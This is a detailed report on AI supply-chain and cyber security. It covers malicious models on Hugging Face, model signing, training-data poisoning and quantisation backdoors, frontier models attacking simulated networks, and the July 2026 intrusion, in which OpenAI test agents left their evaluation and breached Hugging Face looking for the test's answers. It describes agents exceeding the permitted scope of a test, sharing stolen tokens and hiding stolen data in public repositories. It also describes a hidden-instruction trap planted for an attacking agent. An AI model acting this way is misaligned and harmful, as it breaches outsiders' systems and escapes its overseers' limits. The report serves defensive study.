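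The agent put three attacks in the repository. The first was remote code that, if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, would run the program before the library read any weights. The second was a pair of malicious pickle files, which current versions of PyTorch block by default. The third was a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted environment in which libraries process templates. Transformers restricts templates well enough to stop this, but some other model servers do not.

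Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had uploaded it. It then sent the agent's own secrets, including its OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks, to a public Hugging Face repository. JFrog used this data to identify the agent, but the person directing it remains unknown.

The account came back five hours later under another name. Its new model contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code looked for folders and databases that a particular model-hosting service seemed to use, so the agent may have been preparing to attack that service. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found that the places for storing stolen data were empty, so it knows of no real victims.

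None of these methods was new, and the agent's mistake exposed the whole operation. The agent's speed is more worrying, because it apparently tested nine malformed repositories between its two main attempts. An attacker who can make and test variants that quickly will find gaps in a scanner sooner than one who writes each file by hand.

The program sent its stolen data to Hugging Face, using a token the agent had placed in the code. Egress control would probably not have stopped this on a server that fetches its models from Hugging Face, because the address would already be permitted. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) reports that another attacker, the operator of a malicious npm package, did the same in April, keeping stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A company can close this gap by allowing its servers to download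 from the hub but not to upload, or by fetching models through an internal mirror.

### How common malicious models are

Published counts of dangerous models range from a handful to tens of thousands. They measure different things.

| Count | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, early 2024 | Models on Hugging Face | Models that took hidden actions when loaded | About 100, of which ten truly malicious |
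| Protect AI, April 2025 | More than four million model versions | "Unsafe or suspicious" issues of many kinds | About 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 public model repositories | Models with malicious templates or hidden programs in GGUF files | 5 |
| JFrog, late November 2026 | A campaign on Hugging Face and GitHub | Pages that led visitors to malware elsewhere | 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories |

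Protect AI and Hugging Face published these figures in April 2025, but The Next Web repeated them in May 2026 as evidence that the problem had grown. The larger number referred to 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. The affected models make up 1.2% of the versions or 3.7% of the repositories, depending on how Protect AI defined a model. They averaged nearly seven issues each, so the 352,000 figure is a poor measure of how many people had done something wrong.

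The false alarms that Qin and colleagues found show that an "unsafe or suspicious" issue also doesn't require bad intent. Their sample came from popular repositories, where malicious files are presumably rarer, so their findings don't show that all of Protect AI's warnings were false too. The count is best read as the amount of material that deserves a closer look.

Düzgün counted only models clearly built to attack users, which explains much of the difference. Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000, but only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. A malicious pickle or Python file would not have counted.

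The scan also covered only one day. Hugging Face had disabled the agent's 13 repositories two days before it, and the attackers behind the game cheats created most of their pages three or four days after it. The fake Privacy Filter had been gone since May. A count taken at one moment will miss most attacks that last only hours or days.

Deliberately malicious models are therefore probably very rare as a share of what a hub holds, and certainly much rarer than the vendors' totals suggest. A user's risk depends more on how they choose a model than on that share. An engineer who follows a link from Meta's own website to a well-known Llama repository faces little danger from the attacks in this section. Someone who searches for an uncensored version of a newly released model and picks a trending result from an unfamiliar account is at greater risk, because several of these attackers put their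 files where such a search would find them.

### How a model signature works

Scanning is meant to detect whether a file is dangerous. A signature lets users check whether a file is exactly what a particular person or organisation published, which is easier to establish. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, with contributions from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. It then published a specification so that other tools could use the same format.

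Suppose a developer wants to sign a repository that contains weights, a settings file and a chat template. The signing program calculates a checksum for each file and lists the file names and checksums in a manifest. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key, a number that only the developer should have. It saves the signature in a small separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

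Larkfield's engineer downloads everything and runs a program that uses the developer's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the signature matches the manifest. The program then recalculates every file's checksum, and the check fails if any differs from the one in the manifest. The program should also reject any file that the manifest does not list, because otherwise an attacker could add a malicious script without changing the signed files.

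The engineer still needs to know which public key belongs to the developer. The specification allows several methods, including keys that a company manages itself and Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in to Sigstore with an existing account and receives a certificate that links the signature to that account and expires within minutes. The engineer tells the checking program which account to expect. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so the developer can notice if somebody else signs under their name.

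The person behind Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have approved it. The signature therefore protects Larkfield only if the engineer has already decided that the model must come from OpenAI.

### Which attacks a signature would have stopped

The table assumes that every honest developer signed their models and that every user checked for the signer they would reasonably have expected. It also includes the leaked tokens that Lasso found in 2023, because signatures are most useful in that situation.

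| Attack | Signer the user would have expected | Would the check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | Nobody in particular | No |
| Fake Qwen2 | Alibaba | Yes |
| Fake Privacy Filter | OpenAI | Yes, if the user checked before running the script |
| Malicious repository using the Diffusers flaws | Depends on the model | Only if it imitated a known developer and the user checked before loading it |
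| Mir2k and timdedid models | The uploader | No, because the uploader could sign each version |
| The AI agent's models | The uploader, as both claimed to be adapted versions | Probably not |
| Replacing Llama 2 with a leaked token | Meta | Yes, because the token does not include Meta's signing key |

Signatures work well against impostors and against anyone who alters an honest developer's files, including an intruder in the hub's own storage, but they don't stop a stranger from publishing malicious files under their own name. A company could block those files too by accepting only a short list of signers, though this would rule out most of the models on Hugging Face.

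Converted models are particularly hard to verify. When somebody converts Meta's weights to a GGUF file, every checksum changes and Meta's signature no longer applies. The person who converted them can sign the new file, but Larkfield would then have to trust that person. Larkfield could instead download the original, check Meta's signature and do the conversion itself, which takes more work but leaves one fewer stranger to trust.

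Few developers sign their models, though Nvidia has signed those in its own catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes but does not require it, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found in a 2024 study of four registries that very few did. Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, had by far the most. Where signing is voluntary, it tends to be so rare that users cannot treat a missing signature as a warning. If Hugging Face required signatures from its largest publishers and checked them automatically, it would protect many users who will never check signatures themselves.

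### AI bills of materials

A signature shows who published a file but not what went into it. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components in a form that software can search. It may record the original model, later training, datasets, licences, software packages and checksums. The two main formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024.

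The list is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If Larkfield had had a list for each of its systems when Düzgün published the names of the five malicious models, it could have searched for them in a few minutes. Without one, somebody would have had to ask every team which models it had downloaded, and some people might not have remembered. A list that included the original model would also help find converted copies of a model that later turned out to be unsafe.

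But the accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the information its author supplies. The training data section is often blank because many developers do not disclose that data. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, offers a tool that generates a bill of materials from a model's Hugging Face page. This is convenient when the page is accurate, but the imitation Privacy Filter had a page almost identical to OpenAI's, so the tool would presumably have generated an almost identical one for it. Signing a bill of materials would show who wrote it, but not whether its contents were true.

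These lists are still much less common for models than for ordinary software. But an organisation can benefit from making its own, because it knows which files it has downloaded and can calculate their checksums even if the developer provides nothing.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

A model that somebody has trained to misbehave can pass all these checks. Its harmful behaviour comes from its weights, which are ordinary numbers, so there is no function for a scanner to find. The signature is genuine if the developer signed the model, perhaps without knowing that anything was wrong with it.

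In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much harmful training data it takes to poison a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce nonsense after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. A hundred did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

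This experiment is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a set share of the data to teach a model simple behaviour. People had tended to assume that this was necessary, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, the researchers chose a harmless effect that was easy to measure, and did not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model write insecure code or leak data. Later training might also weaken the documents' effect.

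The person who supplies the weights can manipulate them more directly. Quantisation makes a model smaller by rounding its weights, so many slightly different numbers become the same number. An attacker can therefore train a model to misbehave after quantisation, then adjust the original weights until the unquantised version seems normal, keeping the changes small enough to disappear in the rounding. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study, demonstrated this attack with three language models and nine GGUF formats. In one test, the proportion of insecure code that the models wrote differed by 88.7 percentage points between the original and quantised versions.

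So Larkfield's engineer could download a malicious model, test it thoroughly, convert it to GGUF with trustworthy software and end up with a model that behaves differently from the one they tested. The engineer should therefore test the version that will read the claims. Even that may miss behaviour triggered by an unusual phrase, because nobody can try every possible input. The remaining protection is to limit what the model can do, for example by giving it no tools it doesn't need and having an employee check its summary against the original claim before the company refuses to pay.

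## From late 2025: AI models that find and exploit flaws

Finding a new flaw in widely used software used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Few people could do it, and most of them had more attractive targets than a company like Larkfield. A frontier model can read a program's source code for a small fee, so more people can afford to look for flaws. Models also help attackers study published fixes faster, which leaves users less time to install them. One person can also run many copies of an agent, each working on a different target. The risk is greatest in shared software, because a flaw in a package mirror or in Nvidia's container toolkit exposes every organisation that uses it.

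### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures these skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

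Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

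A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance, though the first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

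Neither range had anyone defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to get in. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, the first failure might alert somebody, who could close the gap before the second attempt.

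AISI also estimates how long a task models can handle, using a separate set of self-contained security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its staff timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. From a model's successes and failures, AISI calculates the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

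In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models can handle was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become nearly three times as long at the November rate and nearly six times as long at the February rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used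 a 50% success rate, so its task lengths are not comparable with AISI's, but the growth rate it found is similar.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range separates the corporate, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic and runs software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

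Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the fastest run took just over five hours, while AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

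The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. This is probably the most important finding, because an attacker who can only follow known methods cannot make progress against a network with no known weakness.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

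AISI nevertheless describes its results as a minimum, since larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but they might do worse against a company with people watching for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own.

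The missing defenders may not be much of a caveat for Larkfield, because an insurance company of modest size probably has nobody reading security alerts overnight. If 30 such companies had networks no harder to break into than Zero Energy, an attacker could expect to pay about $5,040 to break into all of them, based on the median cost.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in existing software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on easy challenges, 15% and 30% on medium ones, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to what models find difficult.

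### Cheap attempts with open-weight models

A company that keeps its model closed can refuse harmful requests and ban accounts. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because users can run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals. Defenders therefore have some time to prepare while open models lag behind closed ones.

Haigh, citing AISI's work, puts the gap at four to six months and expects open-weight models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Open models were about seven months behind on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

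One full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeded. A weaker model may need many more attempts or never succeed. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can spend $1.19 on each of a thousand companies and ignore the failures.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said the attackers had got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and it banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

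Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download, so its contribution was to run them quickly and against many targets. It also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so its operators had to check what it told them.

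Anthropic's evidence for Claude's role in the attack differs from its evidence for who was behind it. Anthropic could read the activity on its own service, so it was in a good position to judge what Claude had done. The percentage of the work it attributed to Claude is less certain, because it depends on how one counts a unit of work. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than honest users did. Anthropic also first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

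Anthropic said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attribution may well be right, but Anthropic published very little that would let anyone else check it. Other researchers criticised the lack of technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which organisations could have looked for in their own records.

### The Marimo intrusions

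The security firm Sysdig published much more detail about an attack on 10 May 2026. The attack began with marimo, an open-source notebook for writing and running Python code in a web browser. A flaw, CVE-2026-39987, let outsiders run commands on a notebook's server without logging in. Sysdig had recorded the first attempts to exploit it within about ten hours of its disclosure in April, so owners of exposed notebooks had little time to protect them. Nothing links those first attempts to AI.

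*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes what followed in May. The attacker copied two sets of cloud credentials from the notebook's server and used them to fetch a login key from a secrets store at Amazon. The attacker then used the key to log in to another server and copy an internal database. This last stage took 113 seconds. Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but his timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32, or nearly 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause before the attacker used the stolen credentials.

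Sysdig attributes the later stages to an AI agent, for four reasons:

- The attacker asked for database tables with names typical of one kind of AI software, although nothing on the server identified the database. One of the names does not occur in that software.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands separated and shortened their results in ways that would help a program read them.
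- The attacker took passwords and names from earlier results and used them in the next step.

The first reason is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before opening one and could have taken its name from that list, though that is very little time for a person to read a list and write the next command. The note in Chinese is also ambiguous. Clark argues that nobody could have typed it while sending commands from six addresses less than a second apart, but he also writes that a new block of commands arrived every ten seconds. A person could have pasted prepared blocks at that pace.

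Clark acknowledges that a careful human programmer might produce any one of the formatting signs. He argues from the combination, which makes an agent the most likely explanation. Sysdig did not identify the model, the attacker or the victim.

The evidence from a second attack through the same flaw, on 29 May, is better because Sysdig had set a trap by hiding an instruction in an error message. Clark (2026) reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that the attacker's software followed the instruction. A person would probably have ignored it or never seen it. An ordinary program that visits every address it finds might have responded, but the attacker's software also reacted to a second, invisible instruction elsewhere.

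This attacker broke out of the notebook's container because the owner had given the container access to the program that controls all containers on the machine. It then used a token stored in the container to read the cluster's secrets, including database passwords and an OpenAI key. Wiz's researchers had followed a similar path at Hugging Face in 2024. The same precautions would have limited both attacks, since a container that runs a notebook does not need to control other containers or read every secret in the cluster.

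Clark concludes that agents have changed the cost of such attacks more than they have changed what attackers can do. Both marimo cases fit that view, since neither required a new technique after the first break-in. An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar network without anyone writing a script for that network.

Words such as "autonomous" can exaggerate how much AI models do on their own. In July Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack that an agent had carried out in full. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objects that a person still directed the model. That person seems to have been unskilled, because the attack did not save the keys needed to unlock the victim's files or give an address for paying the ransom.

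### Old weaknesses at greater speed

Since September 2026 the NCSC has recorded a rise in break-ins that use tools that let AI agents test a network's security. Companies use these tools on their own systems, but criminals can download them too. Two of them, Artex and Cairn, are free, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Artex is the agent that JFrog linked to malicious models on Hugging Face.

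These attackers have mostly not needed new flaws. They look for systems that anyone on the internet can reach, try weak passwords and misuse interfaces that developers left open. The NCSC warns that an agent may take only minutes to find a weakness that nobody had noticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers often pair the tools with cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. LLMjacking supplies such resellers, so a company whose credentials are stolen can end up helping to pay for an attack on another.

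Nobody has published a good count of these attacks. The NCSC's annual review gives 1,831 reported attacks of all kinds, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figures don't separate out attacks that used AI, and they end on 31 August, just before the reported rise. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an application open to the public, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. Larkfield can take steps against each of these without knowing whether an attacker is a person or an AI agent.

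### Security tests that reached outsiders

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, and a mistake in the setup can expose real computers to attack. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during such tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and it ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

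The people who ran the package had not agreed to take part in a test. To them it would have looked like any other supply-chain attack, and they would have had the same reasons to inspect their machines and replace their tokens.

Tests by Meta and Google have also reached outsiders, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic's procedures. AISI, an independent tester, told OpenAI on 3 August that models had exceeded the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The instructions had specified which networks the models could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone.

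The tests took place on controlled ranges, which limited what the models could damage. Testers can use a written rule to tell a model what they want, but they also need a barrier that works when the model breaks the rule. The safest arrangement for a test that involves attacking computers is a network with no route to the internet. AISI ran Zero Energy on such a network. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test whose environment had a route to the internet.

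### The same models in defenders' hands

Maintainers can use these models to find flaws before attackers do. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the source code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into attacks, and only two worked, in a test version without some of Firefox's protections. This apparent advantage for defenders was short-lived. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working attacks. Mozilla also used Mythos Preview on Firefox and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release that April.

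Mozilla employs security staff, whereas many software packages depend on one or two volunteers. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, ended its rewards for reporting flaws. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and many of the others were plausible text written by a language model. Yet Stenberg had praised a researcher whose AI tools led to about 50 corrections in curl, and who had checked the results before sending them.

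Better models reduce the number of false reports, but maintainers then have more real flaws to fix. They have to write, test and release each fix, which takes more work than the hour or so needed to dismiss a false report. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, wrote in 2026 that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more people.

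When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. The figure suggests that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, but it is not a fair measure of how maintainers perform over time, because Anthropic had only recently begun reporting the flaws.

Models can also write fixes. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. Those results date from August 2025, and today's models would probably do better. A maintainer still has to check that a fix doesn't break something else, which is harder to automate when a program has few tests.

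Large, well-funded projects can probably keep up with the reports, but small ones often can't without help. Companies that profit from a package could pay for that help, and anyone who reports a flaw that a model found could include a tested fix.

Users then have to install the fixes. Haigh advises organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, which makes the security exception to a package waiting period more important. Larkfield can update its own package mirror the same evening, but it has to wait for the cloud provider to update its rented machines.

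## July 2026: the intrusion into Hugging Face

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into the machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. By Monday they had reached several internal clusters, the company's private network and some of its source code. The agents had left the test environment of an OpenAI security evaluation. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and were looking for them.

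Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before either company knew where the attack had come from. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent. They differ on some points, mostly on how far the agents got.

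### Valid user tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset on the hub. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent checked that the tokens gave write access to the platform. It then passed them to other agents through a message board that the agents had improvised on OpenAI's package mirror.

Lanyado's team had found more than 1,600 such tokens in 2023, and Hugging Face had since expanded its system for detecting and cancelling them. The system missed these 14, perhaps because they were not in their usual form. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent "reconstructed" them, and a scanner that looks for a fixed pattern will miss a token that somebody has shortened or split up.

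The tokens let the agents create repositories and upload files, as any account holder can, but gave them no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Cancelling the tokens earlier would therefore probably have delayed the attack without preventing it. The tokens also put their owners at risk, because the agents could have altered repositories that those accounts controlled.

### A dataset service that trusted uploaded settings

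The agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software with which Hugging Face's workers load a dataset and its settings.

They began with a flaw that let them read files on the worker. The flaw involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets in which one file can refer to data kept in another. An agent uploaded a dataset that referred to a file on the worker's own disk, and the worker opened that file and returned its contents as though they were the first rows of the dataset. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the service restricted which web addresses a dataset could use but not which local files.

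No code ran at this stage, but the agent still obtained the worker's secrets, tokens and source code, according to the timeline passages that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents then found a way to run code. Some dataset settings can contain templates, which software fills in with values, and the worker did not restrict what a template could do. Transformers processes chat templates in a restricted environment to prevent this, so the danger was well known. One agent confirmed that a template could run a command but refrained from running one. The first command ran on a Hugging Face worker soon afterwards, at 17:24 on 11 July.

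Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described both flaws as ways to run code, but the later timeline corrected this. OpenAI also reports that another HDF5 technique made a worker return a small part of its memory.

Both of the main flaws existed because the software treated the uploader's settings as if Hugging Face's staff had written them.

### Secrets within a worker's reach

The agents next installed a program on the workers. It fetched instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face, and uploaded the results there. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers. Egress control would have done little to stop this, because workers have to contact the hub.

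The damage from there depended on what a worker could access. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the temporary credentials of the machine that a worker ran on. These let the agent look up details of that machine and its container, but the cluster's permissions blocked its requests for wider information and for stored secrets.

An agent running on an unreleased OpenAI research model drove most of the attack. It used a worker's access to request new tokens from the cluster, moved into a container with greater rights and gained root access to the machine, which gave it full control. OpenAI confirmed root access on at least one production machine. noze reports that the agent had programs running on 11 machines, though this does not show that it had full control of each.

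The machine credentials came from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each machine temporary credentials. In 2024, Wiz had accessed such credentials from a container on the machines where Hugging Face ran customers' models, and Hugging Face said then that it had resolved the problem. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the metadata service for every container in the cluster only after the July attack. The earlier fix probably covered the systems Wiz had tested but not the dataset workers, although both handle strangers' files.

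### Credentials that opened other clusters

One of the credentials the agents found belonged to a connector, a shared program that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. According to noze, a setup error had placed the connector's account in the group with the highest administrative rights. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

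Accounts differ on how much access the agents gained. noze describes administrator rights over several clusters. OpenAI reports access equivalent to an administrator's in one connected cluster, though it also calls this access "read-only". In another cluster, the agents created a container that could reach everything on its host machine. OpenAI's account is narrower and more specific, so it is safer to rely on, but it still includes the power to change Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

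They also obtained the key that Hugging Face used to sign certain identity tokens. Anyone with such a key can make new tokens that the company's systems will accept, so the company has to replace the key as well as cancel the stolen tokens.

Another stolen key gave access to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects its staff and servers securely over the internet. The agents used the key to connect an outside machine to the network, which put 181 devices within reach, according to noze. The key also let them bypass the network restrictions on Hugging Face's source code.

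noze argues that the attack succeeded because of badly managed identities more than flaws in code. That seems right about how far it spread. The agents needed the unknown flaws to get in, but if the workers had held only narrow credentials, much of the damage might have stopped at the dataset service.

### What the agents copied

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, or to CyberGym, a related one. OpenAI gives more detail, mentioning a private 16MB archive and a 731MB file from one user's account. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They read an internal database but did not change it, and noze reports that network records rule out large-scale copying from it.

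Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating the five datasets as the full reach of the intrusion. The number also reflects what the agents were searching for. If Larkfield had kept sample insurance claims in a private dataset, an attacker looking for such data could probably have read them with the same production credentials.

The agents put some of what they copied into public Hugging Face repositories, where other agents could collect it, and encrypted part of it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a company that monitors online threats, describes two of these repositories. The company catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including largely intact stolen files.

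That is useful outside evidence of what happened, and it also shows that the exposure went beyond OpenAI's agents. Anyone who found the repositories in time could have downloaded the same files. The uploads in the catalogue cover less than nine hours of the attack, so other copied material may have been public elsewhere. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

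### Whether the public models and the supply chain were clean

Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also said it had verified that its software supply chain, specifically its container images and published packages, was clean. OpenAI's later report provides a check on how much those assurances covered.

| Part of the platform | What Hugging Face stated on 16 July | What OpenAI reported in August |
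|---|---|---|
| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No changes to models |
| Public datasets | No evidence of tampering | Agents published malicious datasets and kept stolen data in public repositories |
| Container images and packages | Verified clean | No release containing the agents' code |
| Private source code | Not covered | Agents downloaded four repositories, altered a private repository and triggered its automated build |

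On 13 July, the agents used a stolen key to alter the source repository. They opened a draft pull request, a proposal to change a project's main code, and this triggered the project's automated build. The build ran their code, which sent a signal to an outside address. Nothing from the proposal reached the main code, a release or a production system.

noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code or build instructions, and that its container images and packages matched their expected checksums. The finding about the code is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account unless it refers only to changes that remained after the agents' version had gone. noze itself mentions the pull request.

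Matching checksums show that nobody replaced a finished package. They would not reveal malicious source code that had gone through the normal build, as happened in the first two bad releases of Ultralytics. The fact that the agents' change was never merged is therefore stronger evidence. A build can be dangerous even if it leads to no release, since LiteLLM's attackers stole publishing tokens from such a build, but OpenAI describes only the signal in this case.

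Hugging Face's assurance was accurate for the software it distributed, but "supply chain" was too broad. The term normally includes the source code and the machines that build the software, and the agents had reached both. The assurance about public datasets holds only if "tampering" excludes the agents' use of repositories for their own purposes. Larkfield would have had no reason to discard a model it downloaded that weekend, but it was relying on the agents not having tried to hide anything in a release.

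### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and credits this system with discovering the break-in by connecting several signals. According to noze, several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face did not prioritise them enough or connect them. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late.

Rob T. Lee writes in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that one reason for the delay was that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's response team reviewed. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend also caused delay.

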